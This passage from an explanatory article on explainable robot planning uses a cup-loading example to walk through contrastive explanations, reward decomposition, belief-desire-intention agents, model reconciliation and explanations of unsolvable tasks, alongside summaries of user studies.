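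The difference was statistically significant, but the reported figures suggest that the test treated every answer as independent, even though answers from the same person tend to be correlated. The study also had no group that saw only the original plan, so it supports highlighting the differences between two plans but doesn't show how much the alternative plan itself helped. It tested only whether people felt satisfied, not whether they understood the plan.

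Several participants wanted more than a side-by-side view of two plans. They asked for the logic behind a decision, or for an explanation written as a sentence. The seven-step table likewise shows that the robot puts the cup down, but the teammate has to work out that the robot does this because it needs an empty hand.

*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a method that stores facts about two plans and their qualities, infers which plan is better, and narrates the facts on which the plans differ. The method left out more irrelevant facts than an earlier one, and the robot would need less time to deliver the narrative. The researchers had not yet tested the narratives on users, and they listed simplifying the language among their next tasks.

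### Continuous time and quantities

The planning language that Krarup and colleagues used can express how long an action takes. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to systems in which quantities such as a car's speed also change continuously between actions. The cup robot would be such a system if it had a battery that drained as it drove.

Sarwar's thesis covers questions such as why an action didn't happen before or after a certain time, why it happened so often, and whether a faster or shorter plan exists. To check for a faster plan, a program can set an earlier deadline, run the planner, and tighten or relax the deadline according to the result. Sarwar also built a tool with a web interface that lets people try this with two planners.

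When a planner for such a system finds no plan, it may be impossible to tell whether none exists or the planner might never finish, because no algorithm can settle every planning problem of this kind. Sarwar therefore added a separate check of which states the system can reach within a set limit. If none of them meets the goal, the robot can say that no plan exists within that limit.

### Splitting the expected reward

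A robot trained by reinforcement learning may have no plan to compare, only an *action value*, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This is the robot's estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The robot normally picks the action with the highest value. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that says it went left because the value of going left was −0.181. That could well be the highest value available, but the person who asked can't tell what it means.

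*Reward decomposition* splits the value into parts that have names. Chakraborti and colleagues list it among the ways to explain why a policy prefers one action to another. For the cup, the designer could give separate rewards for loading, time and damage:

Q(s, a) = Q_loading(s, a) + Q_time(s, a) + Q_damage(s, a)

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for loading the cup, loses 1 for every action, and loses 20 if it chips the cup. A chipped cup still goes into the dishwasher. If the robot opens the door first, the risk of a chip is 2%, so the expected loss from chipping is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If it fetches the cup first, it has to set the cup down and grip it again, which raises the risk to 5% and the expected loss to 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

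| | Door first | Cup first | Advantage of door first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Time | −6.0 | −7.0 | 1.0 |
| Damage | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The robot can now answer, "Opening the door first saves an action and makes me less likely to chip your cup." An engineer can see from the same table that time accounts for more of the difference than damage does, so the robot would open the door first even if it ignored the risk of chipping the cup.

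The parts only add up if the robot calculates each of them for what it will actually do next. If it calculated the damage for the most careful behaviour and the time for the fastest, the total wouldn't match any way the robot could behave. The method also needs a reward that somebody has divided into meaningful parts, because a robot that learned from a single overall score has no named parts to use in an explanation. The table also doesn't show why the risk is higher in one case. Cruz and colleagues consider the method suited to specialists in reinforcement learning.

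### Stating the chance of success

For everyone else, Cruz and colleagues propose the probability that an action will lead to success. The robot that went left could then say that going left gave it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. To compare two actions, it could say that one has an 85% chance of success and the other 38%. They describe three ways to get the number:

- **Memory:** The robot records every action it takes during training. It divides the number of times it took an action in successful attempts by the number of times it took it at all.
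- **Learning:** The robot learns the probability alongside the action value, which takes less memory.
- **Introspection:** The robot calculates the probability from the action value with a logarithmic formula, so it doesn't need to store or learn anything else.

If the cup robot opened the door first in 120 training attempts and succeeded in 114 of them, the memory method gives a success rate of 114 / 120 = 95%. If it fetched the cup first in 80 attempts and succeeded in 68, the success rate is 85%. These counts include clumsy attempts from early in training, so the rates may understate how well the robot performs now.

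Cruz and colleagues tried the methods in three simulated tasks, two where a robot navigated and one where it sorted objects using camera images. The two methods that needed fewer computing resources gave results close to those of the memory-based method. The robots didn't yet generate the sentences themselves, and the researchers didn't test whether people found the explanations helpful.

The chance of success also leaves out the time and resources an action takes. In the original cup task, nothing ever goes wrong, so both ways of loading the cup always succeed. If the robot compared only their chances of success, it would have no reason to give for its choice, although one plan is clearly shorter.

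### Beliefs and goals as reasons

A *belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent* is a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans. People explain their own choices in similar terms, so the agent's reasons need little translation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) finds those reasons in a *goal-plan tree*, which has the agent's main goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. The agent must complete every branch under some goals but can choose one under others.

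Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, get a coffee from a colleague called Ann, or buy one in a shop. The agent begins by getting its own card. Asked why, it has six reasons:

| Kind of reason | Where it comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | A goal above the action in the tree | It wants coffee from the kitchen |
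| Belief | A condition that allowed the action or ruled out another option | It has its own card; a staff card is available; Ann is not in her office |
| Valuing | A preference over another available option | It prefers its own card to a colleague's; it prefers the kitchen to the shop |

If somebody asks why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, most of these reasons are irrelevant. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee in either case, and Ann has no bearing on which card it used. Winikoff's method removes the reasons that don't explain the difference, leaving only that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

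Winikoff then generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter the contrastive explanations were than the full ones. When the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

A BDI version of the cup robot might have two routines, one that starts with the door and one that starts with the cup, and a preference for the first. If asked why it didn't fetch the cup, it could truthfully reply that it prefers to open the door first, but this doesn't explain the preference. The programmer may have based the preference on a count of the actions, but the tree doesn't include that count. Winikoff notes that designers can add how each option affects things the agent values, which would let it give a more precise reason.

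### When explaining made things worse

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and the third got none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

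People trusted both machines more when they got contrastive explanations rather than full ones, by around half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six situations, contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the robot had done the right thing. But people didn't rate them as better explanations. When Winikoff showed participants both kinds, participants preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest.

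Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the robot had acted correctly than people who read nothing. In one of these, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. Its full explanation included the reasons "I want to cook pancakes, I want to make pancakes". Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations reduce confidence, and cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's advice.

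The experiment probably underestimates the value of explaining. Every participant, even those given no explanation, first read a description of the situation. In the pancake scenario, they read that the first side was ready and that the robot had a spatula. The group without an explanation therefore already had the useful reasons, and the full explanation added mostly unnecessary detail. Someone who walks into a kitchen and sees a robot do something odd gets no such description. All the robots in the study also behaved sensibly, so higher trust was always appropriate, whereas an explanation of a faulty robot's behavior might rightly lower trust.

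The result is still a good argument against listing every reason the robot has. Which reasons people find useful also depends on the situation. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examined this in a survey of 33 people about a kitchen robot.

### Vague questions

All contrastive methods need to know the foil, and ordinary questions often leave it unclear. "Why didn't you fetch the cup first?" can mean at least three things to a planner:

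| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick up the cup before opening the door | A plan with seven actions |
| Make going to the table the first action | A plan with seven actions, but perhaps not the one the person meant |
| Open the door with the cup in the hand | No plan |

The second version can lead the robot to explain the wrong plan. Once the robot is at the table, it can pick up the cup and continue as the teammate expects, or it can leave the cup there, go and open the dishwasher, and come back. Both plans have seven actions in total, so the planner may return either. If it returns the plan that leaves the cup behind, the robot's reply will be about a pointless trip to the table that nobody suggested.

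*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018), an earlier paper from the same research group, gives a similar example with two drivers, two trucks and two packages. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so asks why the first package isn't in the same truck as the second. When the program forces the first package into that truck and plans again from the beginning, the planner moves the second package to the other truck. The new plan satisfies the constraint but still leaves no truck in reserve.

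Borgo and colleagues then tried keeping the original plan up to the user's change and planning only from there. This produces a plan with one truck. But in a version of the problem where one driver starts far away, that driver still makes a long walk to a truck that no longer needs a second driver, and the plan takes 186 units of time. Planning the parts before and after the change separately gives an alternative that takes 104. If the robot showed the user the slower alternative, the comparison would unfairly favor the robot's own plan.

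A wrong guess about the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, may also explain one of Winikoff's results. When the robot flipped a pancake, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which makes sense if the alternative is tossing the pancake in the air. But participants may have been wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment. The useful reason would then have been that the first side was ready, which the method had removed from the explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

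Some questions can't be expressed using the available constraints. "Why did that take so long?" is about the time between two events, which the models used by Krarup and colleagues can't directly limit, so the person has to ask several narrower questions instead.

### The cost of planning again

A planner has to plan again each time it answers a contrastive question. Krarup and colleagues measured how long this took for 840 automatically generated questions about standard test problems, such as scheduling lifts or stacking crates. Most answers took little longer than the original plan, and the median increase was under four seconds for every problem. But one question added almost two minutes, and for 86 questions the planner found no plan within the limit of three minutes, or six for the hardest problem. It failed most often on questions about leaving an action out, 30 of 120.

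Conversations can go on for some time before planning becomes a problem. In a second test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints one after another, and the planner could still solve 20 of the 30 problems at the end. A single awkward constraint usually caused the trouble, more than the number of constraints did. These figures are from 2021, for one planner on an ordinary computer, so the times would be different today.

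For a small task like the cup, the robot can search every state and say definitively that no plan exists. If the planner runs out of time on a large task, the robot can often say only, "I couldn't find a way to do that in three minutes."

Sometimes the person's suggestion is better than the robot's plan, and the robot should say so when asked "Why didn't you do it my way?" On the harder problems, adding a random constraint often produced a plan shorter than the original, in one case by about a third. The original plan wasn't the best possible, and the constraint happened to steer the search away from a bad area.

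### When the person has a different model

Two people can agree about what every action does and still disagree about its cost. If each trip across the kitchen costs 3 and every other action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 12 and the plan that fetches the cup first costs 11. A teammate who finds the robot's driving slow and noisy may weigh the actions roughly this way. Pointing out that the robot's plan has six actions and the other has seven won't persuade them, because they aren't judging the plans by the number of actions.

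Krarup and colleagues allow for this. The person can keep adding constraints until the planner produces a plan they like, and may reject the robot's plan for good reasons. The method doesn't require the robot to know what the person believes, but the two must share a vocabulary for objects and actions.

Replanning with added constraints can't resolve a disagreement about what is possible. The teammate who expects the five-action plan believes that the robot can open the door with a cup in its hand. The domain model doesn't allow that plan, and a constraint can only remove plans that the model allows, so no series of questions will make the planner produce it. The teammate sees the seven-action plan and asks why the robot puts the cup down at all. If the robot forbids that action and still requires the cup to come first, the planner finds no plan, and Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation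 of such failures to other methods. The robot has to correct the teammate's mental model by explaining that opening the door takes an empty hand.

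## Explaining the domain model: starting state, goals and actions

A person can hold a cup in one hand and open a dishwasher with the other, so a teammate who assumes a one-handed robot can do the same will expect the wrong plan. Sakai and Nagai consider such mismatches natural because people and robots differ so much in body and ability that they plan with different models.

Suppose the teammate in the kitchen is wrong about three things:

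| | Robot's domain model | Teammate's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Closed at the start | Open at the start |
| Hand | Must be empty to open the door | Makes no difference |
| Battery | 60% charged | Fully charged |

The robot has plenty of charge for the job either way. Because the teammate thinks the door is open, they expect four actions: go to the table, pick up the cup, go to the dishwasher and load the cup. The robot's plan looks impossible to them as well as long, because it includes opening a door they think is already open.

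### Corrections that make the plan the best one

In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and corrects the person's mental model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out the problem with three ingredients: the robot's model Π, the person's version of it, Π_H, and a plan π that is the cheapest possible in Π. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that turns the person's version into a new one:

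Π_H + E = Π′_H

The explanation is *complete* if the robot's plan is also the cheapest in the corrected version:

C(π, Π′_H) = C*(Π′_H)

Here C(π, Π′_H) is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, or infinity if the plan fails there, and C*(Π′_H) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Each correction adds or removes one fact about the starting state, the goal, or an action's preconditions, effects or cost. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model.

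For the cup, the corrections have these effects:

| Teammate corrected on | Cheapest plan they can find | Cost of the robot's plan in their model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither door nor hand | 4 | Infinite |
| Hand only | 4 | Infinite |
| Door only | 5 | 6 |
| Door and hand | 6 | 6 |

If the robot explains only that it needs an empty hand to open the door, nothing changes, because the teammate thinks the door is already open. If it explains only that the door is closed, the teammate sees that the robot's plan would work but still prefers to fetch the cup first and open the door while holding it. The robot's plan becomes the best one the teammate can find only after both corrections. Correcting the teammate's belief about the battery as well would leave every number in the table the same, so the robot can just say, "The dishwasher is closed, and I need an empty hand to open it."

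The teammate didn't have to name an alternative to get this answer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a complete explanation as the answer to a contrastive question whose foil is every other plan the person could think of. If the person names a foil, the explanation only has to correct their model enough that the robot's plan is at least as good as that foil. For example, if the teammate asks why the robot doesn't just fetch the cup and load it, the robot needs to say only that the door is closed. If they then suggest opening the door with the cup in hand, the robot can explain that it needs a free hand to open it.

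Zakershahrak and colleagues define an explanation more loosely, as any set of corrections that narrows the cost gap between the robot's plan and the lowest-cost plan in the person's model. This definition suits a robot that spreads its corrections over a task. Correcting only the door would qualify, because it reduces the gap from infinity to one action.

The formula treats costs as facts that the robot can correct a person about, which can be a problem when the costs reflect the person's preferences. Krarup and colleagues note that preferences could be considered part of the model, in which case model reconciliation would still apply. The robot would then tell the teammate who dislikes its slow, noisy driving that a trip costs 1, the same as any other action. But the teammate isn't mistaken about how much the noise bothers them, so it makes more sense for the robot to change its own costs.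 The 2017 paper allows this, since the person may either accept a correction or negotiate a change to the robot's model.

### Searching for the corrections

Three differences between the models give 2³ = 8 possible sets of corrections. The search starts from the teammate's model and tries smaller sets before larger ones. For each set, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan in the corrected model and compares its cost with that of the robot's plan. None of the three single corrections passes this test. Correcting both door and hand does, so the search stops without trying all three together.

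The program can save time by starting with corrections that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects. No action in either plan depends on the battery level, so the program would leave corrections about the battery level until last.

Every check requires solving a planning problem, and the number of sets doubles with each new difference. Chakraborti and colleagues measured the search time on block-stacking problems. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. On an easier one, the time rose from 2 to 48 seconds. A modern computer would be faster, but the time would still grow exponentially.

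They also tried replacing the full test with three quick checks. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model. Either that plan must have a lower cost than it did before the corrections, or the person's expected plan must no longer work. Finally, each action in the robot's plan must have a causal link to a later action or the goal. On two of twelve test problems, using these checks took less than half as long as the full test but returned only three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

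Once the robot has corrected the teammate about the door, the robot's plan works, the teammate's four-action plan doesn't, and every action in the robot's plan has a causal link. The quick checks would therefore accept "The door is closed" as the whole explanation, even though the teammate would still be wondering why the robot didn't fetch the cup first.

### Full, minimal and monotonic explanations

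A *full* explanation lists every difference between the two models. It needs no search and is always complete, but it may be very long, and in the cup example it includes the battery, which is irrelevant. A *minimal* explanation is the smallest set of differences that is still complete, which in this example is the door and the hand.

A quicker method, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan patch, lists only the differences in the actions that appear in the robot's plan. In the cup example, it would include the fact about the hand, which belongs to the action of opening the door. It would leave out that the door is closed, because that belongs to the starting state, so the teammate would still expect four actions.

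A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. The 2017 paper shows this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Before it moves, Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person is wrong about three things:

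- They don't know that moving requires a tucked arm.
- They don't know that moving requires a lowered torso.
- They don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

To this person, tucking looks like a wasted action. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm, which is enough for them to see the robot's plan as the best one. Later the person learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still think that tucking affects only the arm, so they now expect the robot to tuck and then crouch before it moves. The plan they had accepted no longer makes sense to them, although everything they have learned is correct.

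A *monotonic* explanation prevents this because it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person discovers later. For Fetch, the smallest monotonic explanation makes two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. Given these facts, tucking the arm is a sensible way to prepare for moving, and this remains true if the person later learns that the arm has to be tucked too. The minimal explanation isn't part of this one, so a robot that started with the minimal explanation couldn't always make it monotonic by adding a fact.

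To find a monotonic explanation, the program searches in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and putting back the person's mistakes. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that still leaves the robot's plan as the best one. In the kitchen, the mistake about the battery can stay, because the six-action plan is still the best. Putting back the mistake about the door makes a four-action plan possible, and putting back the one about the hand makes a five-action plan possible, so the program can skip every larger set that contains either. The robot still has to explain the door and the hand, so the minimal explanation for the cup is already monotonic.

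Ruling out sets this way makes the search much smaller. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, the search had to examine between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models. Even so, monotonic explanations were often slow to find. On problems about planetary rovers, the search for a minimal explanation took under two minutes, while the search for a monotonic one took between 34 and 63 minutes. The explanations were short, with one or two corrections out of ten differences. On delivery problems, however, they had to include four or all five of the five differences.

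A minimal explanation is probably enough for a robot that does one job and leaves. A household robot has more reason to spend time on a monotonic explanation, because it will explain many plans to the same people, and they will also learn about the robot in other ways.

### People giving and receiving corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on students in a study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first of two experiments, participants played a robot in a damaged building. They saw an accurate map with the robot's route beside the map of a teammate outside, which might not show the rubble correctly. They had to mark corrections on the teammate's map to show that the route was possible and that no other was better.

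Each participant explained 12 routes. One group of twelve people could give as many corrections as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another group of ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations. The researchers discarded the data of five more people who had misunderstood the instructions.

The researchers had expected the first group to leave out irrelevant details too. They suggest that the full lists were short enough not to be a burden, and nobody was under time pressure. The experiment shows that people can find minimal explanations when they try. It is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting a mental model, because the researchers had shown them how to mark corrections on a map before they began. More participants thought the corrections were necessary than thought they were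 sufficient, and many added written notes. Some of these were contrastive explanations that compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

Some participants also left out what the teammate could work out by watching. If the robot has already driven down a corridor, there can't be rubble blocking it. A teammate who has just seen the robot open the dishwasher knows that the door was closed, so the robot only has to mention that it needs an empty hand.

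In the second experiment, 27 people each played the commander outside the building, who had the unreliable map. The robot proposed a route, and the participant judged whether it was the best one or merely a possible one. Before judging, they could ask for an explanation, which was either the full list of corrections, the minimal set or a plan patch, chosen at random. In this study, the plan patch also covered one route the participant might have expected, but it didn't always prove that the robot's route was the best.

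Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for each explanation and none for passing on a map. To discourage guessing, the researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although all the routes were possible. Points converted into a bonus of up to $10.

The participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right judgement. They could also tell when a plan patch showed only that a route was possible. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that they had come to trust the robot more. But participants chose when to ask, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the corrections improved their judgement.

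It also cast doubt on the theory's account of when people are puzzled. If people always compared the robot's route with the best one on their own map, they would ask only when the robot's route was worse. But they asked roughly a third of the time when the robot's route was already the best on their map, probably because the penalties made them cautious. More surprisingly, they didn't ask in around 40% of the cases where the route looked worse than another, according to the version that Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues published under the same title in 2019. The researchers attributed this to the limits of human reasoning, since the theory assumes that people can plan as well as the robot.

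These rates are approximate. The 2018 version reports 382 cases that called for an explanation, but 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324 cases in all.

The 2018 version also compares the cost of explaining with the cost of doing what the person expects:

| Robot's choice | Average corrections needed | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best route on the true map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
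| Route the person expects | 0 | 16 |

In this building, two or three corrections cut the cost of the robot's plan by about two thirds. Corrections would save less in the kitchen if the teammate expected the seven-action plan, because the robot could match that expectation with only one extra action.

The search treats all corrections as equally important, but people may not. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. A designer can allow for this by giving each type of correction its own weight, without otherwise changing the search.

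### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows exactly what is in the teammate's mental model. That is plausible in a search-and-rescue team where everyone starts with the same blueprint, but a household robot will usually have to guess. Watching the teammate load the dishwasher isn't enough because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, people's behaviour shows how they would do a task themselves, not what they think the robot can do.

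One option is to mark the doubtful facts in the mental model and give each a probability. With k doubtful facts, there are 2ᵏ models the person might have. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works:

R(E) = Σ P(M), for every possible model M in which E makes the plan the cheapest

Suppose the robot is certain that the teammate doesn't know about the hand, and 90% sure that the teammate knows the door is closed. An explanation that mentions only the hand has a robustness of 0.9. An explanation that mentions both has a robustness of 1, because it works whatever the teammate believes about the door. Sreedharan and colleagues call the second a *conformant* explanation.

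The program can find an explanation by checking only two extreme versions of the model, applying each correction to both as it goes. In the strictest version, every doubtful precondition applies and every doubtful fact that would help is missing. In the most permissive version, none of the doubtful preconditions apply and all of the helpful facts are present. A plan that works in the strictest version works in every possible version. If it is also optimal in the most permissive version, it is optimal in all of them, because the others allow no additional plans.

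Conformant explanations often include things the person already knows. In a search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure about four facts in the commander's model, so that model could be any of 16. The conformant explanation contains three corrections, one of which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust.

The robot can avoid this by asking a quick question, such as "Did you know the dishwasher is closed?" If the teammate says yes, the robot can go straight to explaining about the hand. Sometimes the answer makes the explanation unnecessary. In another exchange from the same example, the commander confirms that they know a certain path has collapsed, so the robot can tell that its plan already looks best to them.

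The same method works for several listeners. The robot combines their mental models into one and marks every fact they disagree about as doubtful. If one member of the household thinks the door is open and another doesn't know about the hand, a conformant explanation covers both points, so each of them hears one thing they already knew. Asking is less useful here because their answers may differ.

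A robot can also do without an explicit mental model if it can learn to predict what people will find surprising. Researchers show people individual steps of a plan, together with some facts about the robot, and ask whether each step makes sense. A program learns from the answers to predict this for new combinations of steps and facts. The robot then searches for the cheapest set of facts after which every step should make sense:

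minimise C(m), subject to f(π, m) = 1

Here m is a set of messages about the robot, C(m) is the cost of giving them, and f(π, m) is 1 if the program predicts that the person will understand every step of the plan π. In the kitchen, people might find it odd that the robot opens the dishwasher before fetching the cup, until they hear about the hand. The robot would learn to mention the hand without representing what anyone believes about it.

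The predictions are only reliable for people who resemble those who gave the answers. The 2020 survey also warns that this method rewards whatever people find satisfying, so it could lead to false corrections unless the messages are required to be true.

If the robot has no data about the person, it can assume that they don't know certain facts. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a method that removes those facts from every part of the robot's model. If everything about whether the hand is empty is removed, the robot in the model can open the door while holding the cup, as the teammate imagines. When the teammate suggests this, the program looks for the smallest set of facts that would rule out the suggestion if restored to the model. Here that set is the single fact about the hand. The method still works if the person knows more than the robot assumed, although the explanation will then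 include some things they already know. It can also help someone who knows all the facts but has lost track of them, because they only have to think about a simplified model.

### Goals and learned objectives

A person can also be wrong about the goal. Suppose the teammate thinks the robot is going to unload clean dishes. Its first two actions, going to the dishwasher and opening it, make sense, but the third, going to the table with an empty hand, doesn't. The teammate needs to be told the goal, rather than more about doors or hands. Model reconciliation treats the goal as one more fact to correct, so the robot can say that it is trying to get the cup into the dishwasher.

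That works when the robot has a goal it can state. A robot that has learned its task from human demonstrations has an *objective*, a formula that scores different ways of moving, and parts of it may be wrong. The person then has to correct the robot's model, so a useful explanation shows them which part is wrong.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on holding the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues express this in a formula for how likely a person is to demonstrate a particular path:

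P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Each φᵢ is a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much that feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is close to zero, any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations almost equally well, so the robot learns almost nothing about how much the feature matters to the person.

The robot looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. If the cup is upright in every demonstration, the person probably kept it upright on purpose. If the distance from the laptop varies widely, the robot may need to ask about it. To decide how much variation should prompt a question, the robot compares the demonstrations with simulated ones, some in which the feature mattered and some in which it did not. It then tells the person that it is uncertain how to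 handle the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

The researchers tried three ways of asking with a real Franka robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. All of them knew that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and keep away from electronics and people. Each person went through all three conditions and gave three demonstrations for each of two features, the distance from people and the distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned objective improved:

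| | Robot only asks for a demonstration | Robot first shows how it would move | Robot names the feature it is unsure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only method that improved the objective on average, and its difference from both other methods was statistically significant. Workload and preference did not differ significantly between the methods. Some participants liked to see the robot's path because it gave them something concrete to fix, while others preferred to hear exactly what the robot was unsure of.

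The improvement depended on how the robot learned from the new demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, it gave that feature more weight, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. It didn't do this in the other conditions because it had no way to tell what people had concentrated on. Without the extra weight, the result for naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as for the other methods. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant.

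So the study gives little evidence that the explanation led to better demonstrations. Its main benefit was that it helped the robot interpret them. The participants' reports support this. After the robot named a feature, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised it, but after watching the robot's path, they often picked the wrong feature.

People could also misunderstand the robot when it named a feature. When it said it was unsure about the laptop, some people demonstrated a reasonable working distance and others demonstrated staying as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. The researchers always chose the right feature for the robot to name, so they tested only in simulation whether it could find that feature itself.

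### Tasks with no solution

A robot may also have to explain why it can't do something. The planner found no plan when the teammate wanted the robot to fetch the cup first and never put it down. This can also happen without any special constraints. Suppose the worktop is full, the dishwasher is closed, and the teammate hands the robot the dirty cup. The robot can't open the door while holding the cup, and it has nowhere to put the cup down. If it said only "I can't do that", that would be true, but the teammate wouldn't know what to do about it.

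When a robot can't do a task, it can look for the smallest change that would make the task possible and give that change as the reason for its failure. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues calls such a reason an *excuse*. Formally, the program changes the problem Π into a problem Π′ that has a solution, and the explanation E is the set of facts on which the two differ. If several changes would work, the designer can score each change by difficulty so that the robot suggests the easiest.

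Here the robot could say, "I could do it if there were room on the worktop." The program has to restrict which facts it may change, or it might suggest that the task would be easy if the cup were already in the dishwasher. The method cited in the survey changes only static facts, which none of the robot's actions can alter. Room on the worktop is such a fact, because the robot can't clear the worktop itself. But the rule also excludes the most useful suggestion, that the teammate could open the door, because the robot can normally open doors itself. A household robot would do better with a list of changes that people can easily make.

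The teammate learns from an excuse what to change, but not necessarily why the task is impossible. To show the obstacle, the program can simplify the model by removing facts for as long as the problem remains unsolvable. Removing facts only removes conditions that a plan has to meet, so if the simplified problem has no solution, neither does the original.

In the kitchen, the program can remove everything about where the robot is, and there is still no way to load the cup, because the cup is in the robot's hand, the closed door can only be opened with an empty hand, and the worktop is full. The program can't also remove the fact about the hand, because the robot would then be able to open the door. The teammate gets a short explanation: "I need an empty hand to open the door, and there's nowhere to put the cup." The survey also describes a version that identifies an intermediate goal the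 robot can't reach, in this case opening the door.

The same technique can help the engineer who wrote the domain model. If a new model has no solution, the cause may be a mistake in the model rather than an obstacle in the kitchen. If the engineer had left out the action for putting the cup on the worktop, the simplified problem would look much the same and would point to the missing action.

A faulty planner could report that a task is impossible when it isn't, so an engineer may want proof. The survey cites work on *inductive certificates*, which provide this proof by describing a set of states that contains the starting state but no state that meets the goal. No action may lead out of the set, so it includes every state the robot can reach.

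In the full-worktop example, the certificate can be a single line stating that the cup is in the robot's hand and the dishwasher door is closed. The starting state fits this description, and no state with the cup in the dishwasher does. The robot can move from place to place, but that changes neither fact. It can't open the door or pick anything up because its hand is full. It can't put the cup down because the worktop is full, and it can't load the cup because the door is closed. A separate program can check these points without repeating the planner's search.

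Certificates for larger problems are rarely this readable. They may be binary decision diagrams, which are compact networks of yes-or-no questions about the state, and can become very complicated. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend them to designers of domain models and planning algorithms for debugging. The teammate with a dirty cup and a full worktop, however, only needs to know which of the two obstacles to remove.

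## Explaining what the robot did and why it failed

Suppose the teammate leaves the room while the robot is working and comes back to find the cup broken on the kitchen floor. The robot's domain model has no action for dropping a cup, and its plan ends with the cup in the dishwasher, so neither can explain the broken cup. The robot needs a record of what happened. It then has to divide that record into events, choose the ones that matter to the teammate and put them into words.

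### Recording events

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) describes how ARMAR-III, a kitchen robot with two arms, keeps such a record. A program runs alongside the robot and adds a line to a log whenever it detects an event. When the robot starts a new step of its plan, the program logs the action, the objects involved and the time. When the wheels get a new target, it logs the next stretch of the route. It also monitors the finger joints, and if they bend or straighten by more than a set amount, it logs that the hand has grasped or released something.

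For the cup, a log of this kind might look like this:

| Time | Action | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00–10:00:09 | Go to the dishwasher | The wheels travel 4 m |
| 10:00:09–10:00:21 | Open it | The fingers close, then open |
| 10:00:21–10:00:28 | Go to the table | The wheels travel 3 m |
| 10:00:28–10:00:36 | Pick up the cup | The fingers close |
| 10:00:36–10:00:43 | Go back to the dishwasher | The wheels travel 3 m |
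| 10:00:43–10:00:52 | Load the cup | The fingers open |

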